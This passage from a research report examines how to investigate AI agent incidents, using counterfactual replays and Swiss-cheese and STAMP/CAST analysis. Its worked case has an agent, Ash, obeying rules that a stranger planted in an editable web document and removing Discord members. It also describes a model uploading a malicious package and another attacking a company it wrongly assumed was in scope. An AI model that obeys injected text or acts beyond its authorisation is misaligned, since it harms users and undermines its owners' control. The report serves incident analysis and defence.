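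In the remaining 51, no incident session ended in harm. This does not prove the reports were wrong or the models are safe, because the true harm rate could still plausibly be as high as 20% after 15 harmless sessions, or 11% after 30.

These 51 replications went into a repair loop, in which other models read the transcripts to determine whether the tested model or the replication had prevented the harm. Older or weaker models then caused the harm in 23 unchanged replications. Another 16 reproduced the harm in later rounds, some because the agent had more turns and others because the builder had restored a product detail that the report omitted. For example, several attacks work only if the product automatically loads an image in the agent's reply, because loading it sends private data to the attacker.

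The loop recovered 39 of the 51, raising the total to 96 of 108, or 89%. A replication counts as reproduced in that total if any model did the harm even once, so the 32 supported replications are firmer evidence about current models. The controls received the same changes as the incident versions, which guards against a builder who just makes harm easier. But repeated attempts still give each replication more chances to succeed.

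Twelve replication attempts never reproduced the reported failure. Seven of them involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the reports of those failures included the harmful command but little of the conversation before it. In the other five, no model took the reported step.

The result also depends on which model builds the replication. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without access to the existing versions, the two versions agreed on whether the incident recurred in only six cases. In seven of the replications that reproduced the incident, including five of the supported ones, every control differed from the incident in more than the hazard, so part of the measured effect may come from those other differences.

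### Why a matched control does not rank causes

A control that removes one hazard can show that the hazard matters, but not that it matters more than the other factors. ROGUE-AI's rules make this limit unavoidable, because a replication is valid only if the harm cannot happen without the hazard. The control's harm rate is therefore close to zero by design, and $\tau_M$ is close to the harm rate in the incident condition. Any other factor necessary for the harm would get nearly the same score in its own control.

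The Replit agent, for example, also had credentials for the production database. Suppose a model wipes the records in half of its sessions. The rate falls to zero if the tests use a temporary database, and also if the agent loses its credentials, since the tests can then no longer reach the live records. Both factors have $\tau_M=0.5$, so a reviewer could cite the experiment in favour of either. In Ash's case, a control in which Ash could not remove people would have a harm rate of zero whatever the constitution contained.

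Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that causes overlap. They took 208 sessions that had ended in harm and cut each one just before its first harmful step. They then had the same model generate the next step five times with no changes and five times under each of several edits. One edit removed the task's request for the harmful step, another showed the hazard in a tool's output, and others repeated a rule or deleted third-party text.

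An edit counted as removing a cause if it passed three tests. It had to cut the rate of harmful choices by at least half, the uncertainty ranges for the rates before and after the edit could not overlap, and a neutral note of the same length could not work equally well. With only five choices before the edit and five after, the ranges don't overlap only if harmful choices fall from five to zero, so the second test probably misses weaker causes.

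A single edit was enough in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 62 of those, at least two different edits each worked, so the experiment supported two or more causes of the harm equally. The most common causes were that the task called for the harmful step (63 sessions) and that the agent never saw the hazard (53). In another 42 sessions, the model saw the hazard and acted anyway, and no edit helped.

### Finding the step

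A reviewer may instead want to know when a run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a tool that can change a run by redrawing an action from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, or swapping the model from some step onward.

Shah's method relies on redrawing. The tool keeps everything before a chosen step, has the model generate that step again, and runs the agent forward many times. If the harm becomes less frequent, the step seems to have mattered. The difficulty is that the model also regenerates every later step.

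Suppose a customer-support agent looks up an order, reads an injected instruction, decides to give a refund it should not give, and then issues it. The model makes this bad decision 60% of the time and always carries it out. Rerunning the agent from the decision lowers the chance of the improper refund from 100% in the recorded run to 60%. Rerunning it from the harmless lookup has the same effect, because the agent then makes the decision again. Rerunning it from the command that issues the refund changes nothing, because the agent has already decided.

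Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference and calls it the point of commitment. In this example, that step is the decision. The rule sensibly excludes the lookup, but it also favors late causes. For Ash, the point of commitment would probably be the decision to remove someone, even if the earliest avoidable mistake was agreeing to write a constitution with a stranger.

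For steps that cause harm only together, the tool can also estimate Shapley values. In an artificial example with two steps that contributed to the harm and one that didn't, it estimated values of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, respectively. The total was 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples like this, where the right answer is known in advance.

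### Giving credit for a repair that works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to grade diagnoses. An agent fails at a back-office task for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries. A second model reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The simulator restores the exact state before that step and carries out the replacement, and the original agent then continues from there five times.

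The score subtracts a placebo, in which the agent's own original action goes through the same procedure. Let $r_{\text{new}}$ be the share of the five continuations that succeed after the replacement, and $r_{\text{old}}$ the share that succeed after the original action. Then

$$\text{score}=r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}$$

When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. An evaluator who didn't subtract this placebo rate could credit a useless diagnosis with those recoveries.

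They tested 13 models on 62 failures the agents made consistently. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes and each model could correct only one.

In one run, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Several models proposed a better email, and the agent then succeeded in five of five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Two other models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none under the placebo. Both repairs helped, so the method accepts both steps.

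Canale and Soulis say that an effective intervention is not the same as a root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a correction at either step could fix the failure. Their score therefore suits a reviewer who wants the cause most worth fixing, if a single action by the agent can fix it.

### Changing the environment as well as the decision

A replay can identify a factor as a cause only if the experimenter can change that factor, as Sharma's simulated payment system showed. In the simulation, four systems, including a payment processor and a bank feed, receive the messages. Sharma can repair any single message or change any single decision and then replay the episode exactly.

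He planted known causes in 545 episodes. In 365 the cause was one or two faulty messages, and in 180 it was the program's own behaviour. The method limited to decisions therefore correctly identified whether the messages or the program was at fault in only 33% of episodes. Repairing the decisions it identified recovered none of the money lost to faulty messages. Repairing the best single message recovered 82.4% of that money, and repairing the smallest sufficient set recovered all of it.

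For example, a customer in one episode had paid, but the confirmation never reached the payment processor, and another message reached the bank feed out of order. The program did not ship the goods, and the merchant lost $28. Delivering either message correctly would have prevented the whole loss. According to the method limited to decisions, the program should have shipped at the start, when it had no evidence of payment.

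Sharma also splits a loss between the environment and the program. Let $L(\pi,w)$ be the loss when program $\pi$ runs in the faulty world $w$. Let $w_0$ be the same world with every message repaired, and $\pi^*$ the best available program without inside information. Then

$$L(\pi,w)=\underbrace{L(\pi,w)-L(\pi,w_0)}_{\text{faulty messages}}+\underbrace{L(\pi,w_0)-L(\pi^*,w_0)}_{\text{the program}}+\underbrace{L(\pi^*,w_0)}_{\text{remaining loss}}$$

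For one rule-based program, these parts were 75.1%, 10.2% and 14.7% of the loss. A part can also be negative, so the parts are not always shares of a whole. One program that shipped at the first sign of payment did slightly better with faulty messages than without them, because a missing message sometimes stopped it from shipping too soon.

A replay of Ash would likewise have to vary both Ash's choices and Chris's setup, such as the open channel and the missing approval step.

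### Checking the copy against the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose a reporting standard for claims that something in an agent's past caused its failure. Under this standard, anyone making such a claim should run the counterfactual, or use a method validated against such runs, instead of inferring the answer from a transcript. They should also measure how closely the restored agent matches the original, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a replay certificate.

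They describe four ways to change what an agent sees of its history, and each has a counterpart in the worked case:

- Repair the history, for example by restoring the constitution to the version that Ash helped to write.
- Keep the words but change their source, so that the same list of bans appears to come from Chris instead of Negev.
- Replace part of the history with harmless text of the same length, in case a long conversation is itself the problem.
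- Insert an error where there was none, for example by adding the list of bans to a conversation in which nobody attacked Ash.

Changing the source is especially useful for testing for authority confusion, because the text stays identical. If Ash removes people equally often for Chris and Negev, the speaker's identity has little effect on its behaviour.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show that restored copies of a run can agree with one another but differ from the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a scripted agent to continue from each. Five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they behaved differently from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that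 decided which tool calls failed. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

The scripted agent retried until it succeeded, so the final result was the same in every case, and a check of outcomes alone would have missed the problem. It is unclear how much such differences affect agents that run on language models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied the standard themselves, nor have they run the larger experiment they outline, which would use eight versions of an agent's history.

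### An experiment for the worked case

Each of the three mechanisms in the worked case can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran an experiment with the same structure on a different question. They varied whether an agent was under pressure, whether its working memory had lost the restrictions on its task, and whether an unauthorised action was available. They tested five models in six settings and ran each model five times under every combination in each setting, for a total of 1,200 runs.

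The agents took an unauthorised action in 55% of runs when one was available and their restrictions were missing. Neither condition alone had much effect. Starting from a safe situation and changing one factor at a time would therefore have missed the danger.

For Ash, the harm could be the removal of a test account within a fixed number of turns. In all eight conditions, Negev would ask in chat for the removal of the same named member. In the real incident, the names came from the document. But if the name appeared only there, deleting the document would make the removal impossible, and the experiment could not show whether a plain request was enough.

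| Mechanism | Version with the mechanism | Version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection ($I$) | The constitution lists the member as banned and tells Ash to enforce the list | The same space holds harmless text |
| Authority confusion ($A$) | Ash receives a neutral note about the server | A note identifies the verified owner and states that only the owner may order removals |
| Poor self-knowledge ($S$) | Ash receives a neutral note about the document | A note states which rules Ash is following and what has changed since it last read them |

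The notes within each row should be the same length. The note about Ash's rules should not mention who has authority, because that would change two factors at once.

Let $p(I,A,S)$ be the harm rate in each condition. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of how agents respond to harmful requests, uses the standard formula for the average effect of one factor in a design like this. For injection it is

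$$\beta_I=\frac14\sum_{A,S\in\{0,1\}}\left[p(1,A,S)-p(0,A,S)\right]$$

The interaction between injection and authority confusion is the additional effect that injection has when authority confusion is present:

$$\gamma_{IA}=\frac12\sum_{S\in\{0,1\}}\Big(\left[p(1,1,S)-p(0,1,S)\right]-\left[p(1,0,S)-p(0,0,S)\right]\Big)$$

With the invented harm rates from the earlier three-factor example, $\beta_I$ is 0.425. On average, injection raises the risk of harm by 20 percentage points without authority confusion and by 65 with it, so $\gamma_{IA}$ is 0.45. A reviewer who reported only the average effect would miss how strongly injection's effect depends on authority confusion.

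Estimating an interaction takes many more runs than estimating an average effect. The table gives the approximate margin of error, in percentage points, at 95% confidence. It assumes harm rates near 50%, where the margin is widest.

| Runs per condition | Total runs | Average effect of one factor | Interaction of two factors | Interaction of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | ±10 | ±20 | ±39 |
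| 200 | 1,600 | ±5 | ±10 | ±20 |
| 800 | 6,400 | ±2 | ±5 | ±10 |

A reasonable start would be about 200 runs per condition, spread across several wordings of the constitution and of Negev's request, since Ash's response depended on wording. Runs that share a wording tend to have similar results, so the margins of error would be somewhat wider than for independent runs. The cost need not be prohibitive. Wang and colleagues' main runs averaged less than two cents per session at list prices, though a conversation as long as Ash's would cost more.

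The most useful comparison for explaining the incident itself is between the condition with all three mechanisms and the three conditions that each lack one. The other four conditions show whether any mechanism could cause the harm alone.

### What gets in the way

A reviewer often cannot replay a hosted model exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model on another company's servers, and none of the four comparable replies matched the original. On servers they controlled, all 34 matched. Comparing how often harm occurs over many runs doesn't require an exact match, as long as the reviewer also reruns the agent with nothing changed.

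The model may also have changed or disappeared. Canale and Soulis point out that an experimenter can keep a fixed copy of a model if its developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but not if the model is available only through a company's service. Wang and colleagues used current models partly for this reason and partly because reports rarely name the original version. Their results therefore show that an incident can happen with current models, which is slightly different from showing what caused the original incident.

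Missing records cause a similar problem. To restore Ash to its state before a removal, a reviewer would need the full conversation, its memory file, its standing instructions and the version of the constitution it had read. The reviewer has to guess whatever is missing, and a wrong guess may leave out the detail that made the agent act.

How an experiment presents a decision can also change the result. *SameFact* (2026) measured how much changing one safety fact affected models' choices. Presenting the decision as a checkpoint, instead of letting the model continue naturally, increased the measured effect by 8.4 to 29.3 points in all six models. Someone replaying Ash should therefore let the conversation continue rather than stopping it to ask whether the removal is safe.

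The hardest obstacle is that nobody can remove poor self-knowledge on its own. Swapping in a better model changes many abilities at once. A note can supply missing information, but its effect depends on how well it is written. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a note that gave both the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, while a note that gave only the hazard left harm at 58% to 82%. If a clear note about authority worked better than a vague one about Ash's rules, the difference might be due to the notes' clarity rather than the mechanisms being tested.

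Anthropic's investigation shows that such tests are useful but difficult. In one incident, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incident to this apparent mistake. When it later edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew that explanation and now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task.

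Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Confusion about authorisation therefore seems to have mattered in that incident.

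## What do the Swiss-cheese model and STAMP put in place of a primary cause?

Replays narrow a list of factors but often leave several equally well supported. Investigators of train crashes and chemical explosions have the same problem, and many of them no longer try to name one main factor. Some use the Swiss-cheese model and look at the safeguards that should have stopped the harm. Others use STAMP, a newer model, and look at who or what was in control and what information they had.

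### Layers with holes

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each a barrier against a particular hazard. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry on a US government website about patient safety, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice might be a convention for marking left and right on scans, another a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a third a check of that mark in the operating room.

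Every slice has holes. Some come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people close to the work, such as a nurse skipping the final check. Others come from latent conditions, such as a rota with too few nurses to do the check properly. These weaknesses exist before the incident and do harm only when something else triggers them. The patient is harmed when the holes in all the slices line up.

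Engineering X's *Bexley train crash* uses the Swiss-cheese model to explain a derailment in which track maintenance, load control and speed control all had gaps. Many trains had crossed the same stretch safely, though some were probably overloaded and some too fast. This train was both overloaded and too fast, and the track was poorly maintained. The driver did not know that goods trains had a lower limit there than the signs showed, because the training centre did not teach the local rule. Driving too fast was the active failure, and the gap in the teaching was a latent condition that could have affected every driver who trained there.

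Reason published many variants of his model of organisational accidents in the ten years between the first version and the Swiss-cheese version, according to Larouzee (2020) in *Good and bad reasons*. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, note that in later versions an accident can happen without any active failure.

### The worked case as layers

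An agent like Ash could have at least five layers of defence against a stranger's orders. The table shows the gap in each layer when Ash removed members from the Discord server.

| Layer | Gap in the worked case | Kind of gap | Does the layer depend on Ash's language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment permissions | Ash could remove people, and non-owners could talk to it | Latent condition | No |
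| Identity check | Ash accepted rules and requests from Negev | Active failure | Yes |
| Separation of instructions from data | Ash obeyed text in a web document | Active failure, made possible by a latent weakness in the model | Yes |
| Self-check | Ash did not track who could change its rules | Latent condition, once Ash had stored the link | Yes |
| Confirmation before action | Nobody had to approve a removal | Latent condition | No |

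The Swiss-cheese model treats Negev's edits as the attack that passes through the holes, not as a layer. This usefully corrects a record that lists only "prompt injection", because it directs attention to the five places where someone could have stopped the attack, two of which were open before Negev made any edits. The reviewer can also see that completely closing any one of these gaps might have been enough, without deciding which mattered most.

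The self-check row shows that an agent with enough access can open new holes in its own defences, which is less common in a hospital. Ash itself stored the link that became a weakness for later sessions, and agents in the study could also rewrite their own operating instructions. A surgeon can skip a check but usually can't delete it from the hospital's rules during an operation.

### When the layers share a model

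Layers give the best protection when they fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, all three fail together in only 0.1% of attacks:

$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.001$$

Ash's identity check, its separation of instructions from data and its self-check were not independent, because the same language model did all three, often from the same conversation. Wording that misled the model about one could also mislead it about the others. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of the Macondo oil well, where the emergency device for sealing the well had redundant parts, but design and maintenance problems defeated them.

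A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $c$ be the share of attacks that confuse the language model so thoroughly that every check fails. In all other attacks, let each check fail independently with probability $q$. The chance that all $n$ checks fail is then

$$c+(1-c)\,q^{\,n}$$

With the invented figures $c=0.08$ and $q=0.022$, each check still misses about 10% of attacks when tested alone, so separate tests would not distinguish checks that share a model from independent ones. The table compares the two kinds and also includes an outside check, such as a person's approval, that fails independently 10% of the time. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 20 attacks succeeds.

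| Defences | All fail, if independent | All fail, if the model's checks share a weakness | At least one success in 20 attacks, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checks by the model | 0.1% | 8% | 81% |
| Four checks by the model | 0.01% | 8% | 81% |
| Three checks by the model and one outside it | 0.01% | 0.8% | 15% |

A fourth check by the same model barely reduces the risk, while the outside check cuts it to a tenth. The last column probably understates the danger from someone like Negev, who used Ash's reasons for refusing one attempt to improve the next.

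### Criticisms and replies

Underwood and Waterson collect several criticisms of the Swiss-cheese model. Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and Leveson consider it a sequential model that oversimplifies accidents by leaving out complex interactions. Other researchers object that it doesn't explain how the holes line up, which makes it hard to apply. Steven Shorrock and colleagues warn that people who apply it too rigidly can attribute an accident entirely to senior managers and overlook what happened at the front line. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement for the model in medicine, reports criticism that the model portrays complex systems as static.

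Reason answered some of these points in a 2006 review, written with Jean Pariès and Hollnagel, one of the critics. As Underwood and Waterson summarise it, the review describes accidents as an "unlikely and often unforeseeable conjunction of several contributing factors" from different levels of a system. The three did not intend the order of the slices to represent the order of events. They also wrote that Reason had never meant the model to be a detailed method of analysis, so it was unfair to criticise it for lacking detail. Others have since added the detail, including the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, whose investigators use a version with neutral language.

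The reply about sequence is convincing. The five layers in the worked case make sense in any order, and two of them were open throughout. But "unlikely conjunction" fits accidents better than attacks. Nobody at Bexley was trying to bring a worn track, a heavy load and a fast train together, whereas Negev kept rewording rules until Ash complied. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the model assumes failures are random, when risk depends on how the system fits together. A reviewer can keep the picture and address this by asking what else would fail with each layer.

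### Safety as a control problem

STAMP stands for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it because she thought models based on chains of failures left too much out. In STAMP, safety depends on keeping a system within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A loss happens when the people, machines and organisations responsible for enforcing those limits do not do so.

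The basic unit of STAMP is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its commands using a process model, which is its understanding of the current state of what it controls. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, the process model becomes inaccurate, and a command that looks sensible to the controller can be dangerous. The control structure is the map of all these loops, from the machinery up to managers and regulators.

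The explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in June 2014 shows why Leveson thinks the idea of failure is too narrow. Operators were restarting a reactor after a maintenance stop and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, gas formed, and the pressure rose. An automatic system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. No instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising, and everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

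Tests had once shown that this was true, but the composition of the catalyst changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The reactor's safety equipment worked as designed until the reactor burst. An investigator looking for a broken part would have found none that explained the explosion.

Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action, each of which has a counterpart in the worked case:

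- A controller gives a command that creates a hazard. Ash sent the command to remove members.
- It fails to give a command that safety requires. Nobody withdrew Ash's power to remove people.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. Ash enforced the bans before finding out who had written the list.
- It keeps something going for too long, or stops it too soon. Ash kept following a live link with no date on which anyone had to review it.

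### Facts and control structure

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the method for investigating a loss with STAMP. Joel Parker Henderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)* summarises Leveson's handbook in five steps: assemble the basic facts, model the control structure, examine each component, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and recommend changes. A reviewer could apply all five steps to the removals on the Discord server.

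The reviewer starts with the loss, which is the removal of members on a non-owner's orders. The hazard is the state that made the loss possible, in which an agent with the power to remove people was obeying rules that a non-owner could change. The corresponding safety constraint is that Ash must not remove anyone unless a person entitled to make that decision has made it. The reviewer then lists the events without judging them, writing "Ash removed the people on the list" rather than "Ash carelessly removed them".

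The control structure comes next. The table lists each controller's commands and feedback. The study did not examine the companies' internal work, so their feedback entries describe what such companies normally receive.

| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Ash's language model, through training | Tests before release and reports from customers |
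| OpenClaw's developers | Ash's connection to channels and tools, through code, default settings and guidance | Bug reports and security reports |
| Chris, the owner | Ash, through instructions, permissions and messages | Ash's replies and activity on the server |
| Ash | Membership of the server, through commands to Discord | Chat messages, documents and the results of commands |
| Discord, the chat platform | Access to the server, through accounts and permissions | Commands from those accounts |

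Negev has no row because nobody had given Negev a place in this structure. But during the incident, Negev also gave Ash orders, through both the chat and the document, and got feedback, because Ash's refusals showed which wording had failed. For a time, Negev's control loop may have worked better than the owner's.

### What each controller did and why

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* shows the level of detail that CAST demands, using a 2006 plane crash in Lexington, Kentucky, as a teaching example. The crew of Comair flight 5191 believed they were on runway 22 when they tried to take off from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft. Their airport chart didn't show the current taxi route. The air traffic controller, who was tired and doing two jobs, also believed they had reached runway 22. The airport had changed a taxiway and relied on official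 notices to tell pilots. The airline relied on a recorded broadcast to pass on local notices, but the broadcast didn't include all of them. "Pilot error" would describe the crew's mistaken belief but leave out the controller's, as well as the assumptions the airport and airline made about notices.

The table applies the same questions to the worked case. Where the study doesn't settle an answer, the table marks it "perhaps", and the last column gives a question a reviewer should ask. Leveson treated gaps in the Moerdijk report the same way.

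| Controller | Responsibility | What it did | Mistaken picture | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to weigh commands by their source | Released a model that could not reliably tell commands from data | Perhaps that frameworks and owners would add the missing limits | Did it test the model on documents that change after the first reading? |
| OpenClaw's developers | Set safe defaults and explain their limits | Let commands run without approval prompts by default | Each gateway has one trusted operator | How do they learn about deployments that break this assumption? |
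| Chris | Decide who may direct Ash and what Ash may do | Left Ash able to remove people in a channel open to non-owners | Perhaps that Ash would check with its owner before taking orders from others | Did Chris know about the constitution before the removals? |
| Ash | Remove people only on an entitled person's decision | Removed the people on Negev's list | The current page was still its own constitution, and Negev's bans were valid | Did Ash reread the page before each removal? |
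| Discord | Carry out commands only from accounts with permission | Carried out the removals | None, because Ash's account had permission | Who received a notice when Ash removed someone? |

Discord's row resembles the Moerdijk case. Discord correctly confirmed that the account had the necessary permissions and carried out the command. OpenClaw's software also worked as its developers intended, but in a deployment with many users instead of one. Neither was designed to check whose wishes Ash was carrying out.

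A thermostat's process model is a single temperature reading, but Ash's was spread over its memory file, the conversation, the document and whatever the language model had learned in training. That made it harder to inspect, and Negev could edit part of it.

### How the three mechanisms connect

In a control structure, prompt injection, authority confusion and poor self-knowledge are faults in different parts of the same loop rather than rival labels. Prompt injection turned the document, which should have been a source of information for Ash, into a source of commands. Because of authority confusion, Ash treated Negev, like Chris, as someone with the authority to give it commands. Because of poor self-knowledge, Ash's picture of its own rules did not show that they had changed or who had changed them.

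Each fault also made the others worse. For example, an agent that lost track of its rules would be safer if documents could never give it commands. The flaw common to all three is a line of command from Negev to Ash that Chris had not approved and that no feedback reliably showed to Chris.

This suggests repairs that someone choosing among the three labels could miss. If Ash's rules were in a file that only Chris could change, and Ash took no rules from anywhere else, Negev could not edit them and Ash could always reliably tell who wrote them. The file would have to be outside Ash's workspace, because Ash could rewrite anything inside it. Negev could still try to persuade Ash in chat, so this would not remove authority confusion altogether.

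### Flaws in the structure as a whole

Some problems are shared between controllers. OpenClaw's developers left owners to keep strangers away from the agent. The researchers who deployed Ash let strangers in, so Ash had to judge each request, which it could not do reliably because of the way its language model processes text. Responsibility for stopping unauthorised orders therefore passed down to Ash, the component least able to stop them.

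Feedback in the other direction was also weak. OpenClaw's developers usually close prompt-injection reports when the injection crosses no defined boundary, so evidence about shared deployments may rarely lead them to change the product. A reviewer would need to ask the developers whether they keep the closed reports and look for patterns in them.

Changes over time also matter, as they did with the catalyst at Moerdijk. When Negev changed the constitution, nothing prompted Ash or Chris to check again. Leveson advises organisations to write down the assumptions that make a system safe and to watch for signs that they no longer hold. For Ash, one such assumption would have been "Nobody but the owner can change the agent's rules." A daily test of that assumption might have caught the problem even if nobody had foreseen a constitution with holidays.

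The last step is to write recommendations. According to Henderson's summary, each needs someone responsible for it, a priority and schedule, and feedback to show whether it worked. Possible recommendations for the worked case are:

| Recommendation | Who would do it | How to tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Require the owner's approval before Ash removes anyone | Chris | Try removals from test accounts without approval |
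| Keep Ash's rules in a file that only the owner can change | Chris | Try to change the rules from a non-owner's account |
| Warn the operator when several people can message an agent with powerful tools | OpenClaw's developers | Set up a shared test deployment and see whether the warning appears |
| Train and test the model on documents that strangers edit after the agent has adopted them | Model provider | Compare how often the model obeys the edits before and after training |
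| Notify the server's owner when an automated account removes a member | Discord | Make a test removal and time the notice |

### Leveson's argument against root causes

None of these steps involves finding a root cause, and Leveson thinks accidents do not have one. She writes that investigators trace a chain of events back until they reach one they are willing to call the root. Doing so gives an illusion of control. People fix that one thing, but the flaws that produced it remain, and a similar accident follows. She compares this to whack-a-mole.

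She also cites the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's point that investigators often stop at an operator's action because it is difficult to continue the search "through" a human. Investigators may be tempted to stop at "the model was injected" for a similar reason, since they can easily find the step at which a model followed the wrong text but have trouble explaining why it did. STAMP directs them to questions they can answer more easily, such as what the model had to work with and who could have limited its powers.

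The choice of model also affects which facts investigators collect. Leveson (2004) argued that accident models impose patterns on an accident and can act as filters, biasing an investigation towards certain events. In an exercise on the Moerdijk explosion, summarised on the website of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018), a team found that CAST raised many questions the official accident report did not answer. The team thought these questions would have guided the original investigators' work if they had used CAST.

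Leveson gives every accident the same root cause, which is that the design or operation of the control structure was inadequate to prevent it. This is a way of rejecting the term "root cause," but a cause shared by every accident can't help anyone sort accidents into categories. An analyst who wants to know whether memory poisoning is becoming more common still needs labels for the separate factors.

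### Cost, length and boundaries

The most practical objection to CAST is that it takes a lot of work. A reviewer must find out what each organisation knew, which may be impossible if the companies don't answer. The result can also be a long list of flaws with no indication of which matter most. For a minor incident, the analysis could easily take more work than the harm justifies.

Underwood and Waterson compared STAMP with other methods on a single accident. On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg, in the north of England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people. The bars holding the movable rails in position had failed one after another. The local manager should have found the damage during an inspection five days earlier, but he forgot to check the points. He had combined the inspection with another task, partly because access to the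 track was limited and staff were short. Network Rail, which ran the track, also did not fully understand how to maintain such points.

Underwood and Waterson analysed the derailment using the Australian Bureau's version of the Swiss-cheese model, STAMP, and AcciMap, which is Rasmussen's method of diagramming events and decisions by level of organisation, from front-line work up to government. They concluded that all three took a systems approach, contrary to what critics of the Swiss-cheese model claim. The Australian method and AcciMap presented the findings more succinctly, while STAMP reflected systems theory more clearly. In the journal version, Underwood and Waterson (2014) suggest that the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness may make STAMP more suitable for research.

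This is good evidence that a reviewer can look beyond the front line without using STAMP. It is weaker evidence about what each method would add to a live investigation, because the two researchers worked from a finished official report, and its investigators had already chosen which facts to include. A method's main advantage may be that it prompts investigators to look for other facts, as the Moerdijk exercise suggests.

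Another comparison suggests that systems methods don't always take more effort. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same ideas as CAST but looks for possible losses before they happen. Leveson describes a study of part of a fertiliser plant that had already had a hydrogen fire. Before the plant opened, an expert team had examined the design using HAZOP, the chemical industry's standard method. Their review produced 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that contributed to the fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the problem with less than half the people and time.

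The study covered one plant, and Leveson, who reports it, is not neutral because she created STPA. She also acknowledges that researchers still need to compare the costs of the two methods. But the 436 actions show that systems methods aren't the only ones that produce long lists.

The objection about boundaries is harder to answer, because someone has to decide which organisations belong in the control structure, and the recommendations will mostly go to those inside it. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Davison, 2025) analyses an algorithm that chose patients for a special care programme. The algorithm predicted future insurance claims instead of medical need, and so gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. The analysis included doctors, administrators, engineers and the algorithm, but it did not include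 insurers or regulators as controllers, so it could not find flaws in how they acted. Leveson's analysis of Moerdijk, in contrast, extended up to government inspectors.

The boundary in the worked case is just as debatable. It leaves out GitHub, which hosted the document, and whoever approved the study. A reviewer who included the study's design would have to say that the system worked in one sense, since the researchers wanted to find out whether such attacks succeed. CAST still requires choosing a stopping point, but it makes the choice visible, because anyone can see who is missing from the control structure.

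### What carries over to AI

Walsh and colleagues also reviewed 100 incidents from the public AI Incident Database and found seven types of loss and 14 types of hazard. They concluded that neither the losses nor the hazards were specific to AI, although the unsafe actions and the solutions might be. Their hospital example also qualifies the advice about outside checks, because it shows that human approval is not always an independent layer. One proposed repair was for the algorithm to advise doctors instead of enrolling patients automatically. According to the slides, this would work only if the doctors did not have the same bias as the algorithm. Similarly, if Chris saw only Ash's summary of why someone deserved a ban, Chris might approve the ban for the same bad reason.

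Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STPA to look for ways people might lose control of AI systems. They point out that an AI system can be a controller and also be controlled. Ash was both, since it managed the server's membership while the provider, the framework and the owner were supposed to limit what it did. Barrett and colleagues also stress that an AI system can create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it. Their framework so far covers only a simple arrangement with one controller, and they leave systems with several agents for later work. They have therefore not tried it on a case like the worked one, which has six agents and more than one person giving orders.

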